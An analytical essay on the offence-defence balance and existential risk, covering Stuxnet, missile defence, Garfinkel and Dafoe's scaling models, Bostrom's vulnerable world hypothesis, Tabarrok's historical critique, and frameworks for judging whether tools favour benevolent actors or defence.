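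Suppose a break-in would be worth $500,000 to a criminal and cost $200,000 to carry out, for a net gain of $300,000. Two firms run the same software, and stopping the break-in is worth $1 million to each. One firm keeps track of its machines and updates them promptly, so it can stop the criminal for $100,000, for a net gain of $900,000. The other has lost track of its machines and has to spend $900,000, for a net gain of only $100,000. By Slayton's measure, which compares these net gains, the first firm has the advantage over the criminal and the second doesn't.

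Her main case is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment facilities. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on her article, concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. It attributes the apparent advantage of attack in cyberspace mainly to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management.

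Another Belfer Center brief takes the opposite view of the same operation, which it calls by its code name, Olympic Games. According to the brief, a high-impact attack is expensive, but this matters only relative to the defender's expenses, which are enormous. In its account, the operation also achieved some of the results of a military strike with less risk of a regional war.

The two briefs probably disagree partly because they count different costs. Protecting a whole country's computers against every possible attack costs much more than Iran spent on dealing with Stuxnet. Slayton seems right that no single figure describes cyberspace. But a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to pay for defenses against more than the one that happens, and an analysis of one operation can easily leave out that extra spending.

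### Protection that helps an attacker

The hardest cases for the idea of a defence-favouring tool are things that protect people and yet make an attack more attractive.

Missile defence is the best-known example of a defensive tool that can help an attacker more than a defender. Suppose two states each have 100 nuclear missiles, and one also has interceptors around its cities that can stop 10. If its enemy launches everything, 90 missiles get through, and the interceptors have achieved very little. But if the state with interceptors strikes first and destroys 90 enemy missiles on the ground, only 10 remain for retaliation, and the interceptors can stop them all.

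Jervis concludes that when peace rests on the fear of retaliation, weapons that provide defence are the offensive ones. The effect of missile interceptors also depends on where they are. If 10 interceptors guard missile silos and each saves one missile from a first strike, 20 missiles survive instead of 10, and attacking that state becomes less tempting. Some arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities and favoured them around missile fields. If someone launches a single missile by accident, even interceptors around cities simply save lives.

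By the same reasoning, Jervis classed nuclear missiles on submarines as defensive. They could destroy cities in retaliation, but they probably weren't accurate enough to hit many military targets, and they couldn't locate the other side's submarines. Two states could each build as many as they liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Such missiles have become much more accurate since 1978, which weakens the example and shows that a weapon's classification can change as the technology improves.

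Shelters can't move or shoot, but they can still help an attacker. A government that could shelter its whole population would have less to fear from retaliation, which is why Jervis counts passive city defences as mainly offensive. A refuge that kept only a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe would hardly encourage a government to start a nuclear war, because almost everyone else would still be exposed. It might matter more to a small group that wanted to release a disease and survive it. When the threat is an asteroid or a natural disease, there is no opponent whose plans a shelter could change.

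Body armour protects whoever wears it, and Jervis points out that criminals can wear bulletproof vests as well as police officers can. In a battle, however, armour may be asymmetric in the attackers' favour, because defenders usually fire from cover while attackers cross open ground and take more hits. If enemy fire would hit 300 attackers and 100 defenders, and armour stops half of those hits, it saves 150 attackers and 50 defenders.

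Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, even though such missiles can only hit planes that come within range. Even forts can help an aggressor, because a country protected from one neighbour can more safely threaten others. In 1936 the German Foreign Minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France couldn't enter German territory and would change their foreign policies.

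### What belongs to the tool and what to the setting

The firmest claims about a tool itself are about what it physically can't do. A fort can't cross a border, whoever owns it. Jervis thinks a few military systems are almost exclusively defensive in this sense, and that a state relying mostly on them could not threaten others. But the owner of a defensive tool may have other weapons, as Germany did, so the tool's limits don't show that its owner can't attack.

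A tool can also count as favouring defenders if, when both sides have it, it usually makes attacking harder by more than it makes defending harder. This should hold across many different pairs of opponents, though there can be exceptions. That is a reason to prefer the tool when nobody knows who the future attackers will be, as is often the case in work on existential risk.

Whether a tool will reduce harm depends on who might attack whom, what they want, how competent they are, and what the protected side will do once it feels safe. Even a real shift towards defence can make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when attack has an intermediate advantage. In that model, a tool that reduced attack's advantage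 from very strong to intermediate would leave both states worse off.

It is often easier to judge which side a tool favours than which side already has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards thinking that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict but have reached no consensus. It leaves that dispute open and examines how advances in AI might make attack or defence easier than it is now. This requires assumptions about who will use the AI and how well, but not about which side is ahead today.

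## Why helping both sides equally can still change the risk

A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally can change the total harm even though it does not change the offence-defence balance. The balance describes a single contest. Total harm also depends on how many people attack, how much damage a successful attack does and how quickly the victims recover, and a symmetric tool can change any of these.

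Suppose an attack succeeds with probability A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's effective effort and D is the defender's. If A is 1 and D is 99, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. A tool that doubles the effect of both sides' effort doesn't change the chance that a given attack succeeds, because 2/(2 + 198) is still 1%.

### More attempts and worse damage

A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally may still make attacking easy enough for more people to try. If 10 people each make one independent attempt with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If 100 people try, it is 63%, even though the defender does as well against each attacker as before.

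With 100 people trying, the defender has to cut the chance of success per attempt to about 0.1% to bring the total risk back down to 9.6%. In the formula above, that takes about ten times as much effort. If one defence works against every attempt, the defender's total effort rises tenfold. If each attempt requires its own guards, total effort rises about a hundredfold, because there are also ten times as many attempts.

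The assumption of independence matters here too. Suppose all the attackers rely on the same trick, which has a 1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is still 1% however many people try, but if the trick works, all 100 succeed. Compared with independent attempts, this lowers the risk to a society that one success would destroy, but raises it for a society that could cope with one success but not with a hundred.

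A tool can also make successful attacks more deadly without changing their odds of success. Ten attempts that each have a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people cause 100 deaths on average. If a success kills a million people instead, the average rises to 100,000.

With guns, aircraft and tanks, the number of deaths grows roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, makes this point in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. It defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army. Its example is a swarm of small armed drones that choose their own targets. It suggests that these could soon cost $100 each, or about $400 per death after allowing for failures and delivery, so $40 million could kill 100,000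 people. The estimate is speculative, but it illustrates how such drones could remove the need for an army. Someone who wants to kill 100,000 people with rifles has to recruit thousands of soldiers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan.

Faster recovery can partly make up for more frequent attacks. Suppose successful attacks hit a city at random, once a decade on average, and the city takes a year to recover from each. The chance of another attack during that year is about 10%. If attacks come once a year on average, the chance rises to 63%. Cutting the recovery time to about five weeks would bring it back to 10%. However, faster recovery doesn't help if an attack leaves nobody to rebuild.

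### When both sides invest more

The formula A/(A + D) and some definitions of the offence-defence balance assume that only the ratio between the two sides' efforts matters. On this assumption, if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, then $6 million will just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often false. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as effective.

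In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates as many troops as it usefully can at a few points. The attacking troops suffer heavier losses than the defenders they overcome.

Suppose there are ten points to attack, each with room for one division, and two attackers are lost for every defender overcome. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each point, and by their formula 0.8 of the attacker's division gets through. If each side has two divisions, 1.2 get through. The number is still 1.2 with three each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five, because half a division at every point is enough to use up a full attacking division. Growing both armies equally therefore helps the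 attacker at first and then helps the defender.

The early rise depends on measuring the number of troops that get through. The share of the attacking army that gets through falls at every step, from 80% to 60%, 40%, 20% and then zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure is reasonable for conquest, since a handful of soldiers can't occupy a country, however large a share of the army they are. But someone with a different goal might see no dangerous early stage.

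The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 fit the model fairly well. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread out. The Allies still suffered heavy losses, and their troops on Sword Beach got in one another's way, so each additional unit sent there would have helped less. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have comfortably defended every beach where they thought a landing was plausible.

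A similar pattern can appear when two sides look for flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can then exploit a given flaw with probability x(1 − x), and at least one of the ten with probability 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
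|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker holds at least one unpatched flaw | 61% | 94% | 61% | 39% | 9.5% |
| Average number of unpatched flaws the attacker holds | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe model software differently from this illustration. They calculate the average number of unpatched flaws the attacker holds, not the chance of holding at least one. They also assume that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found every flaw. Their average, too, peaks when each side finds half the flaws.

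When an attacker needs only one flaw, the chance of holding at least one is the better guide, and it is rather discouraging. A defender who goes from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90% is exactly as exposed as at the start if the attacker makes the same improvement. Large programs are harder still to defend. If a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker holds, on average, about ten that the defender missed. Both sides would have to find 99.99% to bring the attacker's chance of holding at least one down to 9.5%.

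If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it can patch any flaw that both have found. But if programmers keep adding new flaws, the defender has to find them faster than they appear. So Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effect of better flaw-finding tools is unclear in the short run but favours defence in the long run if the tools become good enough.

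They also explain when to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Full protection at one point must stop an attack there, and an attack stopped at every point must fail overall. The defender must eventually be able to protect every point, and until then there must be gaps the attacker can exploit.

Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, so on average a quarter of the missiles get through. If the enemy fires 8 missiles, 2 get through. If it fires 80 and the ship fires 160 interceptors, 20 get through. The ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same, but a ship that survives 2 hits may not survive 20. To avoid this, the ship would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, because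 they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

They left attacks with pathogens for future work. For existential risk in general, their result is less reassuring than it first looks, because a society has to survive the stage when more investment helps attackers before reaching the stage when more investment helps defenders.

### When a few people are enough

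*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes an extreme version of the repeated-attempts problem, in which physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics, but someone would leak or rediscover the secret. They could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but there are too many of them. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks this was luck, because nobody knew it beforehand.

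He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

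- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so the hypothesis covers more than existential risk. He also mentions a narrower version that covers only existential catastrophes.

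Everyone in the story of the glass and the battery has access to the same bomb, but that doesn't make it a symmetric tool, because it helps people cause harm much more than it helps people prevent it. The police can't use their own bomb to stop one from going off in the street. At most they could threaten retaliation, and people in the apocalyptic residual don't mind dying.

A weapon that does more harm per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would be much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological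 weapons.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000. If all of them tried and the police stopped 99%, they would still destroy 80 cities. If a single success were enough to kill billions, the repeated-attempts model implies that police could let through no more than about 1 attempt in 76,000 to keep the total risk down to 10%. Every police force lets through a far larger share of ordinary crimes.

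Reducing the number of such people would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, which has about a 6% chance of being true. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

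A new weapon can also be dangerous when only two governments get it, on equal terms. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track, so they no longer guarantee retaliation. If both superpowers had it, neither would gain an advantage in peacetime, but each would have a reason to strike first.

He also describes cases in which nobody wants a disaster. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming could together cause one. A machine that made everyone's work cheaper but polluted a little would help all its users equally, yet their combined pollution would harm them all.

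Bostrom thinks that only far more effective policing and global governance could deal with most such technologies. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck while software monitors the feeds for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. He doesn't give an overall verdict on whether anyone should build it, and he acknowledges that despots could use it to protect themselves. It could protect a tyrant as a fortress does, but its scale could make the tyranny permanent.

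Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right. The argument from the apocalyptic residual is strong once a weapon exists that is destructive enough and easy enough to make, but the story about glass and batteries is not evidence that such a weapon can be discovered.

### Does the historical record count against this?

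Someone who expects new technology to upset the balance should be able to point to occasions when it has. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, says there is little evidence of large changes, even during technological revolutions. He was responding to arguments about AI, in which one person warns that it will help lone fanatics to make bioweapons and another replies that it will help everyone else to make vaccines. He offers three kinds of data:

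- The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million) since the 1970s. Terrorists now carry more computing power than IBM could then produce, but cyberattacks haven't taken over the world. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and the rising share of it that is online.
- Deaths in war per head of the world's population varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.
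- The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of a million, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it has conquered, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. If everyone has to both attack and defend, a tool that makes one easier needn't change who has power over whom.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds an economic reason for stability. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any defence that works and costs less than the ships it would save, so the more a new weapon threatens, the more defences are worth buying. This is a good reason to distrust predictions that just multiply the number of drones by the price of a ship. But the navy can't buy a defence that nobody has invented, and if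 the cheapest one costs $4 billion, the drones have still done a great deal of harm.

The war data are the weakest part of Tabarrok's case, because death rates don't measure the balance between attack and defence and could stay flat even if it changed a lot. One reader, Ben Stewart, pointed to familiar shifts that the data don't rule out, such as cannons that could knock down castles, or the machine guns of the First World War. Cullen O'Keefe adds in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that a strong defence can raise the death toll by making wars longer, as it did in the First World War. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a large advantage for attack makes wars more likely but also smaller and quicker.

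The link between the offense-defense balance and the outbreak of war is also uncertain. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the history of changes in military technology supports the opposite of the conventional view. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite him for the idea that an offensive advantage on land may make the outcome of a war harder to predict, which could deter cautious leaders from starting one.

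Another reader, Wei Dai, also noticed a gap in Tabarrok's explanation: a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon has nothing they want to defend. David Manheim concluded that if the need to defend has kept the balance stable, bioweapons should worry us more.

O'Keefe, writing about conflict between people and AI systems, points out that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many states have completely conquered or destroyed others, and it did not help the losers that the winners later had to defend themselves. He notes that four states (Russia, Canada, China and the United States) now control about 30% of the world's land, which no four political units could have done 100,000 years ago. A long-run average could be stable and still include temporary advantages large enough to be decisive.

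Some readers discussed what happens if attack and defence both get faster. One of them, finm, saw no general reason why this would favour attack, but suggested that it might if part of the defence has a fixed delay. Suppose an attack takes ten days to spread, and the defenders need three days to analyse it and two days for officials to approve a response. They finish with five days to spare. If a new tool makes both the attack and the analysis ten times faster but officials still take two days, the attack spreads in one day and the response takes 2.3. The tool has speeded up each side's technical work equally, and now the defenders always lose. (finm wasn't sure that this would matter in practice.)

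The most important reply is that a record of ordinary years is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The commenter gwern gives the example of nuclear bombs far larger than any that governments have built, or bombs designed to spread as much long-lasting radioactivity as possible. He says scientists don't seriously doubt that these are feasible, and that nobody has used them because no sane person wants to poison the land they live on. A graph of past war deaths would look the same whether or not such weapons were possible. The restraint shown so far is also a small sample, because fewer than ten states have been able to consider these weapons, and only for a few decades.

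Simple arithmetic supports him. If every century carried a 10% chance of a war that ended civilisation, there would still be a 53% chance of six centuries passing without one. The period from 1400 to 2013 is therefore weak evidence against even a risk that large, and for most of it nobody had weapons that could have ended civilisation. The graph also could only have shown a period that civilisation survived, because nobody would have been left to draw it otherwise.

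O'Keefe looks at the worst wars instead of the average ones and finds that they have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict on Tabarrok's graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several did in each century afterwards. A reader objected that wars may simply have become more global. He found on Google that the English Civil War had killed 4.5% of the country's people, a worse rate than many countries suffered in the world wars, but that war barely affects the world total because it was confined to one place.

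O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point, and it does weaken the evidence that weapons have become more destructive. But it offers little reassurance, because people elsewhere survive a local war and can help rebuild, while a war involving most of the world at once is closer to the kind that could kill everyone.

Tabarrok is more convincing when he says that people who predict a break with the past have to argue for it. The economist Robin Hanson similarly questioned the idea that small groups can do more and more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worried that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

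One of Tabarrok's readers, Marcel D, thought it obvious that rapid-fire guns and explosives had greatly increased the number of people a lone killer could murder in a given time. He is surely right about what such a person could do, but Hanson was asking for a trend in the harm, and few people have wanted to commit mass murder. The harm could therefore stay low for decades while the worst that one person could do kept rising, and the data Hanson wants might show no increase until someone used the new power.

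## Using the distinction to rank work on existential risk

A donor who wants to reduce existential risk might train government officials, fund a laboratory or help a sympathetic politician win office. These projects work mostly by changing what other people do, so their value depends on who those people are and how they use the help.

Aird and Shovelain wrote their 2020 article to help with this kind of choice. They rate everyone a project might affect, from a single person to a whole government, on benevolence, intelligence and power. Benevolence is how well someone's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Intelligence is the knowledge and mental skills that help people make and carry out plans to serve their values, whatever those are. Power is anything else that helps them carry out plans, such as money, political office, charm or physical force.

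Suppose two people sincerely want to help future generations, and one donates to reducing existential risk while the other campaigns against nuclear power stations. Aird and Shovelain would call them equally benevolent. If one of them has a much better plan, that is a difference in intelligence. (They use nuclear power only as an example and don't argue the point.)

They compare the situation to leading a group across an island that has a pleasant forest and a pit of lava. A kind leader who is wrong about where the lava is may walk everyone into it, and strength and charisma make that more likely. Better knowledge of the island would help this leader, but it would also help a leader who wanted the group to burn.

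Suppose a well-meaning foundation spends $10 million a year on a plan that is sound with probability q. If each dollar does a dollar's worth of good when the plan is sound and a dollar's worth of harm when it isn't, the foundation does 10 × (2q − 1) million dollars' worth of good a year on average. That comes to $2 million of good if q is 0.6 and $2 million of harm if q is 0.4, and doubling the budget doubles either amount. Advice that raised q from 0.4 to 0.6 would turn the harm into an equal amount of good without any extra money.

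Aird and Shovelain therefore think that increasing someone's intelligence is safer than increasing their power, and that improving their values is safer still. More intelligence does harm if the person's aims are bad enough, while more power does harm if either their aims or their plans are bad enough. The threshold depends on the kind of help. They suggest that it might be safe to teach an entirely selfish dictator which global problems matter most, but not to teach him biotechnology. The three qualities also amplify one another, so improving the values of a senior official matters more than improving those of someone with little influence.

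They say that making people more benevolent will very rarely do harm, even if those people aren't very intelligent. This seems slightly too optimistic. A rich man who spends his money on yachts has little effect on the long-term future. If he starts to care about it and pays for a plan that is more likely to hurt than help, he does damage he wouldn't have done before. But he now also has a reason to listen when someone explains the mistake.

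A bigger difficulty is that the donor has to judge other people's values and plans, and anyone who wants her money has a strong incentive to seem kind and sensible.

### Influence that is hard to misuse

Carl Shulman's comment on the article suggests a way to rely less on such judgements. He pointed out that people tend to use "power" for a fairly flexible ability to pursue many goals, good or bad. But many resources help with some goals much more than others. When scientists insist on reproducible results, those who find real effects gain prestige but can't easily use it to promote pseudoscience. GiveWell's strict criteria limit its influence over donors in the same way.

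Shulman concluded that people who want to do good should put special weight on tools like science, debate and betting. Flexible power is of more interest to selfish people, and to people whose aims hold up less well under these tests.

Issa Rice's *Asymmetric institution* separates being selective about who gains influence from limiting what they can do with it. Shulman's examples combine the two.

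Suppose 100 laboratories each announce an effect, and half of the effects are real. If a funder gives every laboratory $1 million, half the money supports false claims. Suppose instead that it pays only for results that pass a replication, which has the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of reporting a false one. It then pays about 40 laboratories whose effects are real and two or three whose effects are not, so about 94% of the money supports real findings. This rule also limits a successful laboratory's influence, because if it later announces something false, it still has to pass another replication, whatever its reputation, and has only a 5% chance of doing so.

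Betting has the first feature but mostly lacks the second. Rice notes that people with a good betting record can still say false things afterwards, although further bets will eventually expose them. Winners can also spend their money on anything, which makes it one of the most flexible forms of power.

Shulman also mentioned democracy, which gives power to people who can win elections and then pushes them towards what voters approve of. This constrains leaders, but it favours whatever is popular, which includes the truth only as far as voters are well informed.

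Rice's other asymmetric institutions include Wikipedia's rules about notability and reliable sources, the criteria for acceptable questions on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and bans on political discussion on sites like LessWrong. The symmetric list includes violence, shouting matches, viral content, persuasion tactics and donor lotteries. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. The winner has a good reason to research the choice carefully, but a foolish winner can still choose a bad cause.

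The researcher Stefan Schubert restated Shulman's point in terms of whom to help. One can create structures, norms and practices that enable anyone to do good effectively, instead of or as well as giving flexible power to people who seem benevolent and intelligent. For instance, a funder of replications doesn't need to know which scientists are honest.

Aird replied that the framework technically covers this. It defines intelligence and power by how much they help people carry out their own plans, so a tool that is more useful for good plans gives more power to people with good plans. He agreed that the article hadn't made this clear enough and added two footnotes. He also said that it may often be better to assess the tool than the people who will receive it. That seems right, because a donor usually knows much more about the tool than about those people.

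The distinction can guide what to teach as well as what to fund. Dan, of the Center for Applied Rationality, called it one of the main frameworks he uses to think about rationality. In Aird and Shovelain's terms, his productivity tricks increase power and his reasoning techniques increase intelligence. Suppose someone has time for ten projects, six that each do one unit of good and four that each do one unit of harm, for a net of two units of good. A trick that doubles her speed raises the net to four. A technique that helps her replace two of the harmful projects with good ones raises it to six.

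### How confident a donor needs to be

Suppose a donor can pay for one of two tools. One is flexible, like money or a talent for publicity, and only her side will have it. The other is truth-favouring, and both sides will have it. Let c be the probability that her side is right. Each unit of help counts as +1 if it goes to the side that is right and −1 otherwise.

If the flexible tool provides one unit of help, it is worth c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. This is zero if she has no idea who is right, and 0.8 if c is 90%.

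Suppose the truth-favouring tool also provides one unit of help in total and is three times as useful to the side that is right. That side gets 0.75 units and the other gets 0.25, so the tool is worth 0.5 whichever side the donor is on. The flexible tool is better only if 2c − 1 is more than 0.5, so c must be above 75%.

The threshold rises as the truth-favouring tool gets more selective:

| How many times as useful the tool is to the side that is right | Value of the tool | Confidence above which the flexible tool is better |
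|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 90% |

People often feel surer about politics than the 75% threshold requires, but overconfidence can lead them to choose the wrong tool. Suppose that people who feel 90% sure are right only 70% of the time. A donor who feels 90% sure will value the flexible tool at 0.8 and choose it, when it is really worth 0.4, less than the truth-favouring tool. If her opponents feel just as sure and make the same choice, the two flexible tools cancel out, while two truth-favouring tools would have been worth 1 in total.

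In work on existential risk, c may not be close to 100% even though almost everyone wants humanity to survive, because people who share that aim can still have harmful plans. Aird and Shovelain give the example of a policymaker who wants to benefit all countries and generations but thinks this requires the fastest possible technological progress. They say it might be bad to help such a person gain influence.

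A donor also has to consider how people will behave once they have the power she gives them. Suppose she is 95% sure that they mean well, 85% sure that their plan is sound if they do, and 90% sure that neither will get worse. The product is about 73%, which is below the threshold even though each estimate seems reassuring by itself.

A flexible tool is also less valuable if the other side might get it. Halffull, a reader of Aird and Shovelain's article, suggested asking whether the people who receive an idea are likely to keep it to themselves. In the model, a flexible tool that leaks to the other side is worth nothing, because it helps both sides equally. This risk doesn't apply to a truth-favouring tool that everyone already has. If there is a one in four chance of a leak, the donor should prefer the flexible tool only if she is more than 83% sure that she is right. If there is a one in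 two chance, the flexible tool is worth at most 0.5, so even a donor who is certain has no reason to prefer it.

### When flexible power is better

A strong symmetric tool in trusted hands can do more good than a weak asymmetric one. Suppose a truth-favouring tool gives 55% of its help to the side that is right and 45% to the other. The right side's net gain is 10% of the total help. If a donor is 75% sure that her side is right, a symmetric tool that gives the same amount of help, all of it to her side, has an expected net gain of 50%, five times as much. In the second week of a pandemic, for example, a competent health agency can do more with money and aircraft than with better standards for medical journals.

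Flexible power may also be easier to provide. A donor can write a cheque in a minute, while an institution like GiveWell takes years to build. Aird stressed in the comments that his framework doesn't measure how hard a change is to make, so people should consider that separately. He guessed that teaching people specific facts about existential risks is easier than improving their critical thinking in general.

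The model also gives equal weight to the harm of helping the wrong side and the benefit of helping the right side. If the harm is ten times as large, the tool that is three times as useful to the right side is worth 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, and nobody should build it. The flexible tool is then worth having only if c is above about 91%. When information could help someone cause human extinction, a tool that favours truth or defence may still help the wrong people too much.

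In this model, having rivals who won't hold back doesn't strengthen the case for flexible power. Suppose the donor is 60% sure of her side, and her opponents are about to get a flexible tool. That subtracts 0.2 from the total whatever she does. The total is zero if she gets one too, and 0.3 if she funds the truth-favouring tool instead. At 90% confidence, the totals are zero and −0.3, so she should match her opponents. The confidence above which she should choose the flexible tool is still 75%. This would be different if falling behind once meant that she could never compete again, because a slow-acting tool might then never have a chance to work.

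Some people fear this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all human work. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes the United States and China as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which both might prefer slow development but each fears that the other will go fast. A country or coalition far enough ahead could slow down at the crucial time without losing its lead. Regulation that only some countries obey would put the more responsible ones at a disadvantage.

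Forethought, a research organisation, lists both "empowering responsible actors" and using AI to improve human decision-making among its proposals. But it warns that putting one leader ahead increases the risk of autocracy, and that even a democracy could turn autocratic once human labour is no longer economically or militarily necessary. It therefore prefers plans that divide power, for instance among several companies or allied democracies. Dividing power makes it less flexible, which is closer to what Shulman recommends.

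Forethought also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that. An expiry date limits how long a donor's misplaced trust can do damage, provided the people in power still respect the date when it comes. Forethought says it hasn't examined its proposals deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

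### Captured institutions and flattering labels

Rice warns that people can corrupt asymmetric institutions too. Control of an institution is worth more when more people trust it. Suppose the tool worth 0.5 is a respected institute that replicates studies, and there is a 20% chance that a company with something to hide will take it over. The company could then use the institute's reputation as a flexible tool for the wrong side, worth −1. On average, the institute is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.2. If the chance of a takeover is above one in three, the institute does more harm than good on average.

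An institution can drift from its purpose without anyone taking it over. Another commenter, EdoArad, observed that outside incentives may influence people more strongly than morality does, especially in large organisations. For example, funders try to reward scientists for useful knowledge, but if they reward exciting papers instead, honest scientists may produce those. Aird agreed that incentives matter and placed them under benevolence, but admitted that they didn't fit there very neatly.

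Rice also mentions a halo effect, in which people may trust a scientist's views on foreign policy because she earned a reputation by finding real effects in chemistry. Replication doesn't limit what she says about foreign policy, so her reputation there is flexible power.

The word "asymmetric" is flattering, because it implies that one's own methods favour the truth. The people who drew up these lists enjoy debates, bets and randomised trials, and they classed debates, bets and charity evaluation based on such trials as asymmetric. They may be right, but they probably have some bias. The ban on political discussion is a doubtful case. It might help people reason calmly, or it might mostly suit people who can ignore politics without much harm to themselves.

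Aird and Shovelain's framework carries a similar risk. They define benevolence by reference to the long-term future, so readers who already care about the long-term future will tend to rate themselves highly and conclude that they should have more power. They say their purpose is to set priorities, not to judge people's worth, but the temptation remains. A good check is to ask a method's owners what result would count against them and whether outsiders can obtain it without their permission.

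Existential risk also poses a particular problem for science, betting and charity evaluation, which work because people can eventually see who was right. Nobody can run a randomised trial on preventing human extinction, and nobody could collect on a correct bet that it will happen. People can test parts of the problem, such as whether a mask stops a virus or whether a telescope finds asteroids. But a donor who funded only what these institutions can check would neglect other important work, so she still needs some trust in people's judgement.

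### Defence and the freedom to choose the future

Defence-favouring tools might matter for a reason largely unrelated to which side is right. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers the possibility of an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

Agriculture may be a past example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone deciding that humanity should live this way.

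In future, competition might similarly favour people or digital minds that care only about working and reproducing. If the result were permanently much worse than what humanity could have achieved, it would count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but make life worse. Strong coordination between many states could do the same by agreement. Or defence could become so strong that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

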